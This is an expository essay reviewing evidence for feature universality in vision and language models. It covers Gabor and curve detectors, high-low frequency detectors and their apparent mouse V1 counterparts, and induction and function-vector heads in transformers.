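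The survey included only 3 × 3 filters, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier reports of Gabor filters. A filter with nine weights can represent little more than a single edge or line, and the restriction excluded the larger first-layer filters in which people had seen Gabors, such as AlexNet's 11 × 11 filters. The sample was also weighted towards ImageNet classifiers, which made up 355 of the 647 models. On average, 12 percent of a layer's filters were close to zero and did almost nothing, and in about a tenth of layers more than half were like this. Any estimate of coverage should include these filters, even though a gallery would leave them out.

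Deeper layers are harder to read because an ordinary filter mixes position with channels, the separate outputs of the previous layer. Depthwise-separable networks split the job in two. A depthwise kernel looks for a spatial pattern within one channel, and a second step combines the channels. Babaiee and colleagues trained autoencoders on more than a million of these kernels for each of two sizes, squeezing every kernel into a single number, and then labelled stretches of the resulting scale by hand. They arrived at about ten patterns. In ConvNeXt V2, a recent architecture, these were, from most to least common:

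1. spots with a contrasting surround
2. crosses
3. edge-like first derivatives
4. second derivatives, which resemble bars

They could classify 97 to 98 percent of kernels in small ConvNeXt V2 models, about 80 percent in two other architectures and 57 percent in ConvMixer. The matching rule was fairly generous, accepting a cosine similarity of 0.7. At that level the template accounts for only about half of a kernel's squared variation (0.7² = 0.49), so a classified kernel is not necessarily fully described. Chance would still hardly ever produce such a match in a kernel of 49 weights, so the clusters are real.

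The crosses are the result most relevant to the streetlight effect, because a search for Gabors would have missed them. They became more frequent with depth and made up almost all of the common patterns in the last convolutional layer. Babaiee and colleagues had no established formula for them, and a sum of two Gaussians at right angles came close but did not match the bright centre. However, the survey itself left out the first layer, because earlier work had already found Gabor-like filters there.

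The same group later reduced ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's kernels to eight "master key filters" by repeatedly removing the candidate whose removal reduced accuracy least. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) models them as a Gaussian blob, a sharpening filter and six first derivatives, four of them off-centre. In theory, the variance of position in such a derivative, weighted by the absolute values of the filter's weights, should be twice as large across the edge as along it. The two centred derivatives had ratios of 2.08 and 2.05. A network restricted to the eight idealised shapes was almost as accurate as one with learned filters. However, the selection rule would have discarded a distinctive shape if it contributed little to accuracy.

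In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024), Guth and Ménard found similar agreement in ordinary convolutional networks. They calculated the main patterns of variation among each layer's spatial filters. From the second layer on, the same set of patterns appeared at three filter sizes, on three datasets and even with random labels. The first layer had a different set.

None of these surveys measured the proportion of first-layer filters that are Gabors. They support the familiar claim about Gabors less well than a broader claim that networks trained on photographs reuse a small set of simple spatial shapes.

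### Sampling bias in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about V1, where the Gabor description originated. In *How close are we to understanding V1?* (2005), Olshausen and Field listed several biases in what the field had studied. Electrodes pick up large, active neurons most easily, and researchers looking for a cell to record tend to pass over silent ones. Experiments relied on bars, spots and gratings, which favor cells that respond to those stimuli, and researchers then built theories around the cells that responded predictably.

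They estimated that researchers understood 10 to 20 percent of how V1 operates under natural conditions. They reached this figure by multiplying the share of V1 neurons that experiments had sampled by the share of those neurons' responses that models could explain. If both were 40 percent, for example, the product would be 16 percent. The estimate is rough, but it is a rare attempt to measure coverage, and it came from two people whose best-known result had helped make the Gabor account convincing.

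Walker and colleagues later tested the account without choosing the stimulus in advance, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They recorded thousands of neurons in mouse V1 while the animals viewed natural images, and trained a network to predict the responses. They then used the network to generate the image that should excite each neuron most, and showed these images to the same mice. The images excited the neurons more than control stimuli did. Many looked very different from Gabors, with corners, checkerboards and other complex shapes.

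The visual system of mice differs from that of cats and monkeys, so this doesn't overturn the older recordings, but it does show how a partial description can last. A neuron that prefers a corner will also respond to an edge at the right angle, and an experimenter who shows only gratings will record it as an edge detector. Researchers are less likely to make this error with the first layer of an artificial network, because they can read every weight. The risk is greater in later layers, where they also have to infer a neuron's role from the inputs they try.

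### From the first layer to later ones

A targeted search of the first layer is unlikely to mislead much. Nearly every filter there is a Gabor, a colour detector or something similar, so p, the nameable share in the earlier formula, is near 1, and the features without names can barely change the overall rate. We can't assume the same of later layers. Chowers and Weiss's explanation also depends on the first layer taking pixels directly as input, and it cannot predict a detector for wheels or dogs' heads.

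Yosinski and colleagues tested how far into a network features stay general by copying the first n layers of one network into another, freezing them and training the rest on different categories. With two random halves of ImageNet, the first two layers transferred almost perfectly, the third slightly worse, and layers four to seven clearly worse. Networks that received their own frozen layers back also got worse, because splitting a network separates neurons that had adapted to each other. This separation caused most of the drop in the middle layers, while specialised features caused most of it in layers six and seven.

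Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, dispute that deep filters are specialised. They transferred all the depthwise kernels from a ConvNeXt trained on man-made objects to another ConvNeXt, which they then trained on natural objects, and accuracy stayed at 86.9 percent. Shuffling the kernels between layers reduced it only to 86.2 percent. In ResNet50, an ordinary convolutional network, transferring all the convolutional layers preserved 92.5 percent of the original accuracy, though smaller ResNets lost considerably more.

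The ConvNeXt result concerns a small part of what the network learns, because the weights that combine channels could still change. In a basic depthwise-separable layer with 768 channels and 7 × 7 kernels, the kernels have 49 × 768 = 37,632 weights and the combining step has 768² = 589,824, so the transferred part is 6 percent of the total. If kernels can be swapped between layers with almost no effect on performance, the difference between a wheel detector and a dog detector must lie mainly in how the channels are combined.

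Guth and Ménard also compared the combinations, after rotating one network's channels to line up with the other's. They found similarities between networks trained on different sets of natural images well beyond the first few layers, though these were weaker than the similarities between spatial patterns. This is better evidence about later layers than Gabor filters in the first layer, and the method did not require anyone to recognise a feature.

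## Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

Beyond the first layer, Olah and colleagues based their case for universality on two families of neurons, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. They might have guessed in advance that curve detectors would exist, but they found high-low frequency detectors only because they were going through the early layers of InceptionV1 neuron by neuron.

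### Why the researchers chose curves

The most closely studied curve detectors are in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation. Neurons that combine curves into something else, such as circles or spirals, did not count as curve detectors.

The group wanted to settle a dispute about which features neurons detect, and curves were well suited to this. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that any neuron detects ears or faces. Curve detectors lie between the two in complexity, so a sceptic who accepted them would have less reason to reject detectors for more complex features. Curves were also easy to test, because a computer can draw them at any angle and radius, and the neurons are close enough to the input for researchers to trace their connections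 back to the pixels. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) note in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals.

These reasons made sense if the aim was to show that a neuron can have a clear meaning. But they make curve detectors a poor sample for estimating how often features recur, because simple features that are close to the input and already known from animals are among the most likely to appear in other networks.

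### Seven arguments about one network

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves:

1. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the image to increase a neuron's activation. For these neurons the result is always a curve, and everything in the image is there because it made the neuron more active.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most strongly contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flawed or slightly rotated curves.
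3. Drawings of curves activate the neurons only near the expected orientation, whatever the background. Straight lines and sharp corners have little effect.
4. If someone gradually rotates a photograph that activates one detector, its activation fades while that of the detector for the next orientation rises.
5. The weights can be read as a method for detecting curves. A 5 × 5 grid of weights links an earlier curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, and the positive weights in the grid themselves form a curve. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the later one.
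6. Neurons in the next layer that depend on curve detectors respond to things made of curves, such as circles, spirals and rounded surfaces.
7. The researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the method, and obtained neurons that behaved much like the originals. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the two sets across many radii and orientations and found that the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones.

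The drawings and the analysis of the weights make it unlikely that the neurons respond to something that accompanies curves, such as clock faces, a possibility the photographs alone could not rule out. Olah and colleagues concluded that curves activate the neurons and that each neuron has its own orientation. They could not exclude other triggers, but concluded that any must be rare or weak. They also didn't understand the role of many small weights.

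In a later check of one curve detector, a member of the group sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves, but strong activations are rare. When the group weighted images by their contribution to the neuron's average activation, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total. Some of the remainder were labelling errors, because many of the "unrelated" images turned out to contain faint curves. Even so, the label "curve detector" describes the neuron's strong responses much better than its weak ones.

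### Curves in other networks

All seven arguments are about InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues' evidence for universality was pictures of curve detectors from four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They called this evidence "anecdotal" because they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks.

The pictures are good evidence that each of the four has something like a curve detector. They cannot show whether the neurons in VGG19 would pass the rotation test, or whether their weights detect curves in the same way. The group also wrote that it had found curve detectors in "every non-trivial vision model we've carefully examined", but did not say how many models it had examined or how it decided that a neuron qualified. Most of the models were trained on ImageNet, although the group had seen the same features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs.

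They acknowledged that they had seen "a couple" of low-level features recur, and that further work would have to establish whether such features were the exception or the rule. In terms of the earlier formula, they had a rough idea that u_N was high for two families, but no estimate of u_O.

The group planned to do better for curves, with three articles covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison between models. The index at Distill, the online journal that published the series, lists nine articles on InceptionV1 and related networks, including the first two on curves but not the comparison.

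### Sorting every neuron in five layers

Researchers found high-low frequency detectors during a broader survey of the first five layers of InceptionV1. These layers contain 1,056 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons, and the researchers sorted them by hand into families such as lines, textures and colour contrasts. They considered every neuron in those layers, whether or not anyone had expected the feature it detected.

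The share of neurons left over depended on the layer. In the first, 85 percent fell into the two families that people expect to see there, detectors for lines and for contrasting colours, according to a newsletter summary, Dynamically Typed's *Distill*. By the fifth layer there were more than a dozen families, but many neurons still fitted none of them well. The researchers struggled to describe some neurons that seemed to be a step towards detecting parts of animals but also responded to many other things.

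A neuron's place in a family is also weaker evidence than the seven arguments. The researchers called the families ad hoc and thought only some were real groupings. They had studied a few neurons for months and many others for a few minutes. The share of neurons they sorted into families is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much of the five layers they understood than to a measurement of it.

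People can also group neurons without relying on their own sense of what belongs together. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) introduces an automatic way to find the image properties that account for much of the variation in a group of neurons' activations, and applies it to the first two layers of InceptionV1. Hand sorting was easiest in those layers, so comparing it with the automatic method would be more informative in the fifth.

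### What high-low frequency detectors compute

High-low frequency detectors are named for spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness changes across an image. It is high in fine texture and low in blurred areas. Schubert and colleagues found fifteen of these detectors in mixed3a, the fourth layer, about 6 percent of its 256 neurons.

The photographs that activate high-low frequency detectors often show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen also activates them, and they sometimes respond where there is no object edge. Schubert and colleagues used synthetic patterns to confirm that each detector responds to a limited range of orientations and that the fifteen together cover the full circle.

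They then looked at the weights. For each detector, they approximated the weight from neuron type c in an earlier layer, at position (x, y), as

W(c, x, y) ≈ h(c)·A(x, y) + l(c)·B(x, y)

Here h(c) and l(c) are non-negative numbers that show how strongly each type of neuron belongs to two groups. A and B are maps of where each group excites or inhibits the detector. The calculation uses only the weights and has no information about frequency, yet one group turned out to respond to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. Both largely ignored orientation. The maps were close to opposites, so that B ≈ −A. If H(x, y) and L(x, y) are the combined activity of the two groups at each position, the detector's input is roughly

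Σ A(x, y)·[H(x, y) − L(x, y)]

Suppose A is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and H − L is 2 in fine texture and −2 in blur. Fine texture on the left and blur on the right give 2 + 2 = 4. Fine texture on both sides gives 2 − 2 = 0. Blur on the left and fine texture on the right give −4, which the neuron outputs as 0. This example simplifies the real network, because the researchers ignored some of its non-linear steps when they traced the weights.

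In the next layer, the detectors contribute mainly to neurons that respond to the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty neurons there with the strongest connections to them, eight were boundary detectors of some kind. Many of these respond the same way whichever side is blurred, as one would expect of a boundary detector.

### From surprise to target

Once Schubert and colleagues could describe the feature, they looked for it in other networks. They found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, and a few candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. In the three main comparisons, the neurons were between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network, and each network's family of neurons covered all orientations. They also repeated the analysis of weights for AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and obtained a high-frequency and a low-frequency group each time.

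The evidence for high-low frequency detectors is stronger than the gallery of curve detectors because it compares how the features are built as well as what they look like. InceptionV1 passes its signals through a narrow layer just before the detectors, which might have produced the two neat groups by itself, but the groups also appeared in networks without that layer. The detectors' similar depth across networks is also suggestive, unless the researchers began searching at the depth where they expected to find them.

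Schubert and colleagues still matched neurons by eye. They did not report how many neurons they rejected, whether they tried any network without success, or how similar two neurons had to be to count as a match. By this stage they were looking for a specific feature that had come from a less directed search.

The history of high-low frequency detectors shows that people can miss a recurring feature because they have no description for it, but it doesn't show how often that happens. These detectors became a candidate for universality only after researchers had worked out what they do, and the neurons in mixed3b that nobody could describe never became candidates. So this unexpected feature, like the expected curve detectors, had to be describable before it could become a candidate, and it met that condition later.

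### The missing curve detectors

The survey treated single neurons as the features, so it could not find a feature spread over several neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. In the layer with the curve detectors, the autoencoder's dictionary had eight times as many entries as the layer had neurons.

Gorton called curve detectors a "natural target" because researchers had already studied them so much. The known curve detectors leave some orientations uncovered, including two large gaps. Using the same kind of synthetic curves as the earlier researchers, Gorton found dictionary entries that matched the known neurons and others that filled several of the gaps. Studying single neurons had not revealed these extra detectors.

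The earlier survey had also found "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split one mainly into three parts: a detector for each of the two curves, and a smaller version of the double detector. The smaller double detector may be an artefact of the method, because it shrank and the two single-curve detectors grew when Gorton increased the penalty on active entries.

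The features that fill the gaps are a discovery about InceptionV1. Counting only neurons would have missed them and given the wrong picture of how the network covers the circle of orientations. They also support the idea of superposition, because they were found in combinations of neurons, as that idea implies. For the question of universality, though, the result is closer to confirmation, because the new features belong to a family that already had a name, and Gorton identified them with a test designed for that family. They add to the nameable features known in one network but don't show whether any feature recurs in a second.

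The survey could not classify neuron 44 in the second layer. Gorton's autoencoder broke it down into detectors for brightness gradients at various orientations, for colour contrast and for complex Gabor patterns (edges whose exact position matters little), all families the survey had already named. If most leftover neurons were like this one, the unnamed part of the early layers would be largely familiar features mixed together, and p would be higher than the survey suggested. One neuron cannot establish that, and Gorton presented the results as examples, without systematically defending the wider trend.

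The training set-up also limited which features the autoencoders could capture. InceptionV1 splits some layers into branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton at first trained on one branch at a time, assuming that each feature would stay within a branch. A later run on the whole fifth layer showed that many features spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated in one branch, so the original set-up suited them better than it suited most other features. In 2025, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* still listed an overall account of the network's features as future work.

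### A prediction for the visual cortex

Olah and colleagues suggested a more demanding test of universality. They wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for the hypothesis if researchers found a previously unknown feature in artificial networks and biologists then found it in animals. Curve detectors could not meet this test because biologists already knew about them. Some neuroscientists had told the group that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

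Entezari and Bair (2019) had already made a similar prediction in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*. They started from a finding by Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy (2018), in *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4*, that some neurons in macaque V4, a middle stage of the visual system, respond best to shapes with somewhat blurred edges. Entezari and Bair showed AlexNet 2,534 images of simple shapes at seven levels of blur, then looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most. Some of the neurons involved with blur responded to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. These neurons closely resemble high-low frequency detectors, and they were in the second convolutional layer, where Schubert's group also found such detectors in AlexNet.

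The feature was not a complete surprise. Entezari and Bair expected some sensitivity to blur, though not this kind. They also noted that earlier researchers had found cells in cat visual cortex that respond to boundaries defined by texture.

Entezari and Bair's study happens to show how much a targeted test can miss. Their test with blurred shapes flagged 28 of the layer's 256 neurons, and they identified five of those as detectors of blur boundaries. When they inspected the preferred photographs of all 256 neurons, they counted 36 such detectors, so the test had found about one in seven. Another 16 neurons had the property as a secondary one. The test can miss these detectors because blurring a whole shape increases the response in one half of the neuron's patch and reduces it in the other, so the overall response can barely change or even fall. The count of 36 was a subjective judgement,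 but the test would look thorough only if a stricter definition removed most of the group.

Entezari and Bair predicted that similar cells might exist in the visual cortex, and thought V4 the best place to look.

### The test in mice

The closest thing to a result comes from a mouse study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2023). The researchers wanted to know how much an image can change while a neuron in V1 continues to respond strongly; they were not looking for high-low frequency detectors. They extended the method that Walker's group had used on mice. Besides each neuron's most exciting image, they generated 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to each at 85 percent or more of the maximum. They then showed all these images to the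 same mice.

The varied images produced 75 percent of the response to the most exciting image, not far below the prediction. For many neurons, one part of the patch stayed the same in all 20 images, while the other part contained different pieces of a single texture. The researchers had not asked for this pattern. To test this description, Ding and colleagues built new images from a fixed part and a texture part. These were 86 percent as effective as the varied images, while images made entirely of texture were only 31 percent as effective.

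The texture part also had a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part in about 77 percent of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, and a lower one in about 5 percent. Ding and colleagues then gave their model artificial scenes in which objects and backgrounds had different striped patterns. Nearly every neuron responded most to an image containing a boundary. The two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency for 39 percent of neurons, only in orientation for 22 percent, and in both for 38 percent.

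Ding and colleagues wrote that these cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors, but the resemblance is partial. In InceptionV1, both sides of a detector respond to a general range of frequencies, whereas in the mouse one side needs a particular pattern. The team compared its cells with the published description of the network neurons and did not directly measure how similar the two were. It tested responses to striped scenes only in its model, which is itself a convolutional network. The recordings from live mice confirm the two-part structure more directly than they confirm the preference for frequency boundaries.

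The team's wording became more cautious. The abstract of an earlier version, Ding, Tran and colleagues' *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract leaves this out, and the discussion suggests only that the feature may be common to both kinds of system.

### Why the mice count for more than another network

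A match is strong evidence that a feature is universal if the match would be unlikely were the feature not universal. Suppose a researcher who searches a new network for high-low frequency detectors will find convincing ones 95 percent of the time if the feature is universal, and 50 percent of the time if it isn't, because some neuron among hundreds may look about right. Finding them multiplies the odds that the feature is universal by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Now suppose a mouse study that isn't looking for these detectors would find the same structure 40 percent of the time if the feature is universal and 4 percent of the time if it isn't. That finding multiplies the odds by 10, even though the mouse study was less likely than the targeted search to find the structure.

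The figures are invented, but the mouse study has the properties that make a false match less likely. A mouse's brain did not learn by classifying ImageNet photographs, and its structure is very different from that of AlexNet or ResNet. The method also did not maximise a score for high-low frequency detectors. Further matches found by eye in ImageNet classifiers would add less and less evidence, because researchers would be judging them all by the same lenient standard.

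The test was not completely independent. Olah and colleagues had thanked Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote the mouse study, for discussing links between their work and neuroscience. This connection could have influenced how the mouse team interpreted its cells, but it could hardly have affected the images the team's method generated. The study also tested a different animal and a different brain area from those Entezari and Bair had in mind. Ding and colleagues say researchers should test whether the result extends to other species such as monkeys, whose V1 is organised differently in important ways.

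## Induction heads in language models

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A has just appeared again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. Researchers write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Induction heads have become the standard example of a component that recurs across language models, much as curve detectors are for vision models.

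Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 while working out how very small transformers make predictions. These transformers had attention layers but no MLPs, the layers of neurons that ordinary transformers also contain. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) recall in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the group had noticed several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and named the heads that showed them. As with high-low frequency detectors, researchers first studied particular networks closely and ran targeted searches later.

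### How two heads continue a pattern

An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing the current token with the information stored there. Suppose a model is reading a Harry Potter book, where the name Dursley begins with the token "D". "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, and the model has just reached "Mrs" again.

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "D", it has added a record of "Mrs" to the numbers stored there.
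2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head compares the current token with these records. The record at "D" matches, so "D" gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "D" and raises the probability that "D" comes next.

A single ordinary head could not do this, because without the record nothing stored at "D" would match "Mrs", so models with only one layer have no induction heads. The method works for any pair of tokens, so it does not depend on a memorised list of common phrases. It can also mislead the model. Olsson and colleagues found that, as induction heads formed during training, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had twice mentioned Mrs Dursley.

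### A test for any transformer

Reading this mechanism from the weights is practical only in very small models. For larger ones, Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by two properties, which they measured on random tokens:

- Prefix matching is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token that followed the current token last time. They repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaged this share over the repeats.
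- Copying is the extent to which the head makes the token it attends to more likely as the output. They compared how much the head raises that token's score with how much it raises the scores of other tokens, on a scale from −1 to 1.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for prefix matching when a sequence of N tokens appears twice:

I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, with i running from N + 1 to 2N − 1

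Here aᵢ,ⱼ is the attention from position i to position j, and the n in the subscript is N. In the sequence A B C A B C, N is 3. The second A, at position 4, should attend to the first B, at position 2, and the second B should attend to the first C. If the head gives these positions 0.9 and 0.7 of its attention, its score is 0.8.

Using random tokens makes it unlikely that the head relies on phrases from its training data. The test also requires no labelled examples or knowledge of the model's language or purpose, so anyone who can run a transformer and record its attention can score every head in it.

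The score has no natural cut-off. In Llama-3-8B, about 3 percent of heads score 0.3 or more, and a few reach 0.98. Some researchers take the top 1 or 2 percent of heads in each model. That rule selects heads even in a model with no real induction heads, so the scores matter as well as the ranking.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues used the test to study whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions from earlier to later in a text. They studied 34 transformers, each trained once. Most were small models with one to six layers, with or without MLPs. Six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

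Their in-context learning score compares the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A difference of 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) means the model typically assigns the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5.

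In every standard model with at least two layers, the difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change. The one-layer models formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

They then changed the architecture so that a head could compare the current token with a mixture of each earlier token and the one before it, which made induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models now went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier.

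The strongest evidence came from ablation, which means switching off a component and measuring what the model loses. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate the full-scale models, because the cost grows faster than model size. They graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
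|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used only about 15 training snapshots for the large models, so two changes could easily appear to coincide. The paper also suggests an alternative explanation, that the phase change might be when heads in different layers start to work together. Other useful combinations would then form at the same time as induction heads.

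"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports that, after the phase change, the in-context learning score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. This should have raised doubts about the score. Large models are far better at picking up a new task from a few examples, so the score must be missing much of what people usually mean by in-context learning.

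Later work often conflates three claims about induction heads: that every language model has them, that they work the same way in every model, and that they explain in-context learning. The evidence for these claims differs greatly.

### Which models have induction heads

There is very good evidence that induction heads are widespread. Olsson and colleagues published supporting comments from two outside researchers. Adam Scherlis reported that a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw induction heads form reliably in two-layer models, and Tom Lieberum found likely examples in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores of 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found high-scoring heads in SpiritLM, a model that handles both text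 and speech. Half of the top 50 heads for speech were also among the top 50 for text.

Induction heads can also fail to form in models with more than one layer. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained two-layer models on ordinary English with different context lengths. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed within a billion tokens of training. None formed when only 30 percent of the training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. In further experiments, their formation also depended on how reliably a token was followed by the same token when it reappeared.

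Aoyama and colleagues also found that they could predict when induction heads would form:

tokens needed ≈ e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where B is the number of passages in each training step and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million training tokens for B = 16 and about 410 million for B = 512. Model size made no significant difference, and the predictions correlated with the observations at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

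This is better evidence than another positive result from a popular model. It suggests that induction heads form because text repeats itself and copying predicts the repetitions well. It also gives conditions under which induction heads should be absent, which a search through models trained in the usual way could not have revealed.

### One behaviour and several mechanisms

A high score shows what a head does on repeated tokens, but not how the head does it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different mechanism, in which the earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends to the token there. In the Dursley example, the earlier head would operate at the second "Mrs" and pass on the location of the first, whereas in the usual mechanism it leaves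 a record at "D". Both kinds of induction head would pass the prefix-matching test.

Even the usual mechanism is more complicated than its standard description. The Redwood researchers replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's contribution survived. An exact previous-token rule preserved 99 percent, but a simple induction rule preserved only about 65 percent. Letting the induction rule match two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 percent, leaving about a quarter of the contribution unexplained.

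In the largest models, Olsson and colleagues also found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the right token but make it less likely, so they don't meet the group's definition of induction heads, though studies that use only the prefix-matching score would count them as induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) acknowledge that they identify induction heads by behaviour and that confirming them would require examining the mechanism.

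Induction heads are better evidence for weak universality than for strong universality, as Barez and colleagues use those terms. Models converge on the same operation but can carry it out in different ways.

### Ranking heads by their effect on a task

Researchers can also find out which heads matter for in-context learning by measuring their effects directly, without requiring any particular attention pattern. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) did this for few-shot learning in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A few-shot prompt shows a model several examples of a task and then a new case. For antonyms, the prompt might contain ten pairs such as "hot" and "cold", followed by a single word.

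They first recorded each head's average output on correct prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might be paired with "tall" and the examples no longer showed what the task was. While the model read a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

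effect = P(right answer | head replaced) − P(right answer | head unchanged)

For example, if the probability rose from 0.10 to 0.15, the effect would be 0.05. The strongest head in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had an average effect of about that size.

Todd and colleagues then added up the average outputs of the ten strongest heads in GPT-J. They called the sum a function vector, because adding it to the model's activations made the model perform the task without examples. Over six tasks, accuracy without examples rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

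Only three of the ten heads had high prefix-matching scores on random repeated tokens (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31). Several others attended to the example answers in a few-shot prompt, much as an induction head would, but did not show the induction pattern on random tokens, so a search by prefix matching would have missed them.

This method was less directed than prefix matching, but Todd and colleagues still started with tasks that are easy to state, such as translation or naming a capital city. They examined only attention heads, so an MLP that mattered just as much would not have appeared in their ranking.

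### The case for induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova tested induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair (such as X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random. Llama-3-8B classified 91.3 percent of new sequences correctly after ten examples. Ablating the 1 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten heads, reduced its accuracy to 59.7 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Ablating as many random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 85.9 percent. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell from 88.1 to 73.4 percent when the top 1 percent of heads were ablated, and to 86.9 percent when random heads were ablated.

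Ablating the same heads also reduced the benefit of examples in most of the natural-language tasks. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced the benefit for judging whether a sentence was subjective by 63.8 percent, while ablating random heads reduced it by 11.8 percent.

Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed a token similar to the current one. In the letter task, this reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 65.3 percent, almost as large a drop as removing the heads caused. They concluded that the induction pattern itself matters for few-shot learning.

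This separates the two kinds of head less clearly than it may appear to. In the letter tasks, the blocked tokens included the labels, "Foo" and "Bar". Todd and colleagues had found that heads with a strong causal effect attend mainly to example answers. The labels are the example answers here, so the block would have disabled those heads too. The task also suits a copying head unusually well, because the correct answer is always a word already in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova note that their experiments cannot rule out other mechanisms.

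### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both measures and took the top 2 percent on each. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But in most models, each group scored at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's measure. Ablating many induction heads will therefore probably remove some function-vector heads as well.

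Yin and Steinhardt first ablated the 1 to 20 percent of heads with the highest induction or function-vector scores and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, and the difference was larger in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads.

They then repeated the test without the overlap, sparing the top 2 percent of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and the top 2 percent of induction heads when they ablated function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still clearly reduced accuracy. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

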